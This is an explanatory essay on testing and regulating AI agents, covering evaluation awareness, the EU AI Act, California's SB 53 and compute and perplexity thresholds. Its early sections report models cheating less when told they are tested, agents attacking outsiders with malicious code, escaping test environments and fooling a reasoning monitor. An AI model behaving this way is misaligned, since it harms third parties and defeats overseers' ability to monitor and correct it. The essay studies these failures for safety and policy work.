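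In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a LessWrong user called peralice gave Claude models a task with an incentive to cheat. In some runs, peralice began the prompt with a line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but reduced Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

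Peralice calls the findings very tentative, and they concern cheating rather than attacks. But Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards. If the idea of a test affects its willingness to attack someone as little as its willingness to cheat, then awareness of testing explains little of Mythos 5.1's improvement, and Anthropic's explanation becomes more likely. For Fable 5.2, the same evidence strengthens AISI's doubt.

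That doubt is likely to grow. In Anthropic's own audits, readings of the models' internal activity linked awareness of a test to a particular choice in 32% of conversations for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, the latest of the three. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changed behaviour. Newer models also don't always behave better in tests. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

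The two organisations also measured different things. Mythos 5.1 attacked in 0.3% of runs in AISI's scenarios and took harmful actions in about 30% of runs in Anthropic's simulation. The tests used different tasks and may have used different thresholds for what counted as an attack or a harmful action. Neither figure is a general rate for Mythos 5.1, because each depends on the situations the testers put it in.

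### Why an agent's inputs depend on the agent

The expected-harm formula kept the prompt distribution D separate from the model's probabilities p. That works fairly well for a chatbot that answers single questions, since users decide what to ask. It fails for an agent. After the first step, the input is:

**x₂ = x₁ + y₁ + r₁**

Here x₁ is the first input, y₁ is the model's output, and r₁ is whatever comes back in response, such as a web page or an error message. The second input depends on the model because it contains both y₁ and r₁. By the hundredth step, a large part of the input may be text that the model wrote or retrieved, so two models that start with the same prompt can end up in quite different situations.

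Suppose, with invented figures, that model A's summaries wrongly describe an outsider as a character in the exercise in 10% of runs, and model B's do so in 50%. Either model attacks in 90% of runs after such a summary and in 10% after an accurate one. A tester who gives both models the same summary will find no difference between them, but when the models write their own summaries, A attacks in 18% of runs and B in 50%.

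AISI's replays suggest that Mythos 5 does not fit this pattern neatly, because it kept attacking even after the researchers had corrected its summary. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5 fit it better. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in the 500 simulated exercises it worked through itself, but it often continued Mythos 5's attack when the researchers started it from the record of that attack. Opus 5, which tried in 1% of the exercises, showed a similar contrast. The comparison isn't exact, because preparation alone counted as an attack in the replays, but a model can evidently continue something it would seldom have started.

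One agent's output can also become another's input. In the original incident, the accounts and messages that one run left behind became part of later runs' environment. An analyst who tested each run separately would have missed this.

How well a test environment contains a model depends partly on the model, so a network that contains one model may not contain the next. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models had used a previously unknown flaw to get out of a sealed test environment.

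Testers can still measure agents by counting outcomes over whole runs instead of single replies, as AISI did with its 100 scenarios. They can repeat the count whenever the model, its tools or the length of the task changes. Developers can also keep the rules about permitted targets in the standing instructions, which the agent doesn't rewrite, so that the rules don't depend on how the agent words its summaries.

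### "Just math" and risk "from AI"

Mythos 5 spent many steps pressing a stranger to accept malicious code, although nobody had asked it to deceive anyone. On Andreessen's argument, it has no wants because it isn't alive, but the effect on the maintainer is the same either way. All eight models in AISI's scenarios are functions computed from weights, so that description can't explain why one attacked in 60% of runs and another in none.

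The mathematical view is more useful as a method for studying models than as a reason to reject human terms for their behavior. AISI specified a set of inputs and counted how often each model produced an unwanted sequence of actions, which is close to what Dullien asked for. Dullien's distrust of human terms would also have helped Anthropic in July, when it took the words "this is a simulation" in a model's reasoning as a sincere report of the model's belief. But the better explanation, "motivated reasoning", is still a human term. It predicts that a model will explain away inconvenient facts, and the researchers defined it so that they could count instances of it.

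Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk "from AI" that treat AI as a disaster in itself. They can point out that these agents reached outsiders only because people had left internet access open, switched off filters and monitored them too little. Everything AISI and Anthropic have published supports this. Anthropic also found no sign in its own incidents that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, so the episode doesn't confirm predictions of an AI takeover.

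But rushed work and weak supervision at AISI can't explain why Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5 behaved so differently in the same scenarios. An analyst who looked only at the institution would have no reason to object to swapping one model for the other. The danger in this case was a tendency of the model itself that its makers had not intended and had underestimated.

Evaluators now try to make that tendency matter less. UK AISI requires staff to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default, and its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Evaluators can follow that rule because most tests don't need access to the outside world. A company that buys an agent to deal with its suppliers can't cut it off from other people, so it has to rely more on the model's tendencies and on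 monitoring. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on its own incidents, the ones that block actions as they happen reliably caught the conduct. Another type, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed Mythos 5's attack because it judged from that reasoning that the target was simulated.

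## Rules that measure the model and rules that look at its use

AISI and Anthropic could study both the model and its surroundings because something had already gone wrong, but lawmakers have to decide in advance what will bring a company under their rules. They can measure the model, for instance by counting the calculations used to train it, or look at what people use it for, such as ranking job applicants. Only a rule based on measuring the model can apply before somebody has chosen a purpose for it.

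### Two tracks in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act uses both kinds of rule. One set of rules covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Their developers must document the models and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model carries "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The developer must then also run adversarial tests, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

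The other track covers AI systems and classes some as high-risk because of their intended purpose. The listed purposes include screening job applicants, marking exams and deciding who gets credit. A program that ranks CVs can be high-risk even if the model inside it is small, while a video game that uses the same model is not.

Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies, including in advertising and sales material. A company's claims about a product can therefore change the product's legal class. A chatbot sold for general conversation isn't high-risk just because some employers paste CVs into it, but an employer that turns it into a recruitment tool takes on the provider's duties.

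The two tracks have different timetables, and the EU postponed much of the second one in 2026.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for most of the listed high-risk uses |
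| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as lifts |

The Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Apart from bans, such as the one on nudification, the EU's rules about use are mostly still to come.

### Which side of the line

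A simple formula gives a good estimate of the operations needed to train a language model:

**Operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes roughly four more operations. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24, operations. With 400 billion parameters and the same data, the total is about 3.6 × 10^25.

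| Parameters | Operations | EU line, 10^25 | California line, 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| 400 billion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Above | Below |

The smaller model would cross the EU line if its developer trained it on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. The larger one could drop below it if it used only some of its parameters for each token, as many recent models do, because the formula would then count only those. If it used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, its total would be 3.6 × 10^24, less than that of the 70-billion model.

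In the EU, a developer whose model crosses the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission and can argue that the model carries no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, taking into account its test results and how many people use it. It presumes that a model has a large reach once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access. So use plays some part even in the rules that measure the model.

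### California's compute and revenue tests

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model. The heavier duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

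The revenue test spares small companies the cost of compliance. It has little to do with danger, since a start-up's model could be as capable as a large company's.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to get evidence for later laws. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and the state gets some power to check. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

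The compute test may already be out of date. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the state of the art (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). If that count includes all the training that SB 53 covers, those models aren't frontier models in California. However, the law requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting in 2027.

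### "You can't regulate math"

SB 53 is the successor to a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in August 2024. SB 1047 would have required companies to test large models to make sure they didn't harm people (Myrow, 2024, *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI*). It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths. Eight of the state's members of Congress intervened in the debate, which *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) calls an unusual move.

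Governments can regulate what people do with mathematics, although some opponents of SB 1047 argued that a model is mathematics and therefore can't be regulated. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon and restricted its export, even though encryption is more purely mathematical than any language model. Stock market regulators require brokers to put limits on their trading algorithms. SB 1047 would likewise have regulated an activity, since it covered companies that spent $100 million on a training run.

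The encryption rules also show that the slogan was partly reasonable. A researcher sued the American government for the right to publish an encryption program, and judges held that source code can be protected speech. The government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000. A rule about publishing model weights could raise similar problems, because universities and small companies study and build on weights released by others.

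A more careful objection is that the state can regulate AI but should regulate applications rather than models. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, compared models to electric motors, which go into blenders, dialysis machines and guided bombs. He thought it would make no sense to hold the motor's manufacturer liable for the bomb. In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), the researcher Jeremy Howard distinguished releasing a model from deploying it. A released model is a file of numbers that does nothing until somebody runs it inside a product. Howard argued that lawmakers should regulate deployment, since a developer who releases a model can't guarantee what others will build with it.

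The phishing email supports Ng and Howard, because nothing in the model could distinguish the fraudster from the honest colleague. But regulators do sometimes test components. Aircraft engines need their own certificate before anyone installs them, because one faulty design would endanger every aircraft that used it. A language model that behaves dangerously is a similar case, because the same weights can go into thousands of products. If anyone can download the weights, regulating deployment also comes too late to stop criminals from deploying them.

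Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He wrote that a law focused on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. This is the socio-technical objection to a rule that measures only the model. Yet a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the same compute threshold but placed lighter requirements on the companies above it.

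### Why regulators count operations anyway

Newsom's complaint about size is largely right. The number of operations measures how much computation went into training a model, and developers keep learning to achieve more with the same amount. Suppose that each year they need a third as much computation as the year before to reach a given level of ability. If a model takes 2 × 10^25 operations this year, an equally capable one would take about 7 × 10^24 next year and fall below the EU line.

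The count also leaves out most of what determines harm. In the expected-harm formula, it is somewhat related to the model's probabilities but unrelated to the other terms.

Regulators still count operations because this works better than the alternatives before a model exists. Nobody can test an untrained model or survey its users, but a developer has to plan the computation in advance to pay for it. The count uses the same unit for every company, and regulators don't need a list of exemptions to spare everyone who can't afford a large training run.

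*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using the count only as a first filter to select models for closer examination, and basing safeguards on tests. The AI Act comes closer to this than SB 53 does. Under the AI Act, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold can contest its classification, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below the threshold. Under SB 53, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is outside the definition whatever its test results.

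### A limit on how well a model predicts text

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure based on what training achieves. OpenAI's chief scientist suggests in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

Perplexity is calculated from the same penalty that developers use in pretraining. In the three-word model, "dog" had a probability of 0.67 after "the", for a penalty of 0.41, and "barks" had a probability of 0.94 after "the dog", for a penalty of 0.07. The average penalty is 0.24, and perplexity is e raised to that power, or about 1.27. A model that gave each of the three words a probability of one third would have a perplexity of exactly 3, so perplexity works like a count of equally likely next words, and lower is better. Researchers often quote the average penalty itself,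 called loss or log-perplexity.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what those capabilities will be. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to pass each limit until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

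OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, with limits that loosen as safety methods improve, and they call perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respect it or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

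Perplexity has a clear advantage over counting operations because it stays the same if a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with a third of the computation, whereas the count falls. An employee of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, made this point in a personal comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Developers can also watch the loss fall during pretraining and stop when it reaches a limit.

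Comparing companies is harder, because they cut text into tokens differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its perplexity per token look lower. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, each with a total loss of 12. If one model cuts the sentence into 12 tokens, its loss is 1.0 per token and its perplexity is 2.7. If the other cuts it into 16, its loss is 0.75 per token and its perplexity is 2.1. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the difference, as long as both companies used the same text. Somebody would have to choose that text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

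### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

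As evidence that it misses a lot, he compared OpenAI's figures with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. Faisal gives the values.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. Three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

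A model with a low loss is capable, so a limit on loss would catch some capable models. But it could miss others, since a model with a higher loss may be even more capable. The limit might also have had very little effect for long periods. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while its products improved a great deal. Pretraining has advanced quickly since GPT-5.3, although OpenAI concedes that it measured this on a small amount of text.

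Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an example of how to game the measure. A developer could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite. In a less obvious version, one token in 500 contains a Z and the model gives each of these a probability of one in 10^30, for a penalty of 69. That adds about 0.14 to the average, which would move a model from 0.70, inside the range that worries Pachocki, to 0.84. Larsen and colleagues think an auditor would notice the missing Z but might not catch subtler tricks, or might be unable to tell whether an unusual choice of data was a trick.

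Kaplan's third point is that if a limit applied only to pretraining, labs would put their effort into reinforcement learning. That would make the model harder to trust, because reinforcement learning can reward it for cheating on faulty tasks. Labs could also develop better training methods while they waited and use them all at once when the limit rose, in which case the limit would only have delayed a jump in ability.

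The figures in the table count against the proposal even if Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, is the one pointing them out. Larsen and colleagues accept most of the same weaknesses but still favour the limit, because it would slow progress for a while and give labs a first standard to improve. They also want the limit to cover progress in training methods, and they want a reasonable third party to judge compliance. Their argument holds only if labs would add those further limits later instead of treating the first one as enough.

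Kaplan would replace the single number with three measures. The first is a capability score taken after post-training, which describes the finished model. The second is whether the model can evade safety monitors, which depends on the monitors as well as the model. The third is how much AI is speeding up AI research, which can't be measured without looking at how a company works. He also wants outside auditors inside the labs.

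### Harm before release

An AI agent can do damage before its developer sells it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. By mid-October the European Commission had asked the two companies how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations, possibly that month.

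Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover such tests, because it excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Act's high-risk rules don't cover them either, because breaking into a simulated network is not one of the listed purposes. Most duties for those purposes also won't apply for another year.

The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and the Commission could argue that these tests qualify because the agents reached the real world. The Act's definition makes that harder to argue, because it describes such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and these companies meant their agents to stay inside one. The Commission would have an easier case where the model was already on sale when it was tested, as some of Anthropic's were. Both companies have also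 signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, under which developers of the most capable models assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release.

California's SB 53 had a similar gap. Pho reports that when OpenAI's agents broke out and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the state said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold. Most incidents that companies must report under the law involve death, injury or a risk of catastrophe. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The law does cover companies' internal use of frontier models in one respect, because large developers must send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in that use.

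A rule to close this gap would have to cover the test itself. Whenever a developer gives tools to a model above a certain level of ability, the rule could require either isolation from the internet or a live monitor and someone able to stop the run. A regulator would need a measurement of the model to know when the rule applied, and an inspection of the test environment to know whether the developer had followed it.
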